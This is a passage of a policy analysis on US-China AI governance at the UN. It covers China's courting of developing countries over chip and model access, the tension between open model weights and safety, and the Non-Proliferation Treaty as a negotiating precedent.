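All 193 members of the UN General Assembly have a vote, and many of them want more access to AI. According to Shine, China promoted a General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity and organised a group of friendly countries around the subject. Guo said in January 2025 that AI should not be "a game for wealthy nations", and Xi has warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". American export controls look more like an obstacle to development there than a measure against a rival. China could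 gain support for criticism of the controls without offering a safety measure in return, because other countries would join in for their own reasons. But the Assembly could not force the United States to change the controls.

| Who makes the demand | In talks between the two countries | At the United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Safeguards on Chinese open-weight models | The same, while defending its chip controls to countries that want chips |
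| China | Looser chip controls and equal status | The same, with support from countries that want access |
| Developing countries | Nothing directly | Chips, computing power, models and training |

Developing countries could also ask China for some of its scarce chips, or for help when criminals use a Chinese model against their hospitals. Their interest in access may conflict with safety. A country that relies on free Chinese models because it can't afford American ones has good reason to oppose a limit on publishing model weights, even if both Washington and Beijing support it. A global forum could therefore make it harder to keep dangerous abilities from criminals.

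A Shanghai-based organisation would give China more control over the agenda than the UN does, so the American government is unlikely to accept rules written there. China could still use the organisation to spread its own standards and to show other countries what it offers them.

The two governments could also negotiate with each other first and involve others later. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a wider disarmament committee. Countries without nuclear weapons then pressed for stronger promises on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament, and the final treaty included both. If Washington and Beijing took a draft on AI to the UN, they should expect other members to ask for access to chips and models before accepting limits.

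Such a draft is a long way off. Peter Richardson of the research firm Counterpoint told AFP in September that he didn't expect the incident channel to lead to a comprehensive international framework, though he called it "the first practical guardrail" (Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds*). The two countries can run that channel without anyone else's consent, but they can't use it to settle other countries' claims to chips and models, which those countries will probably keep raising at the UN.
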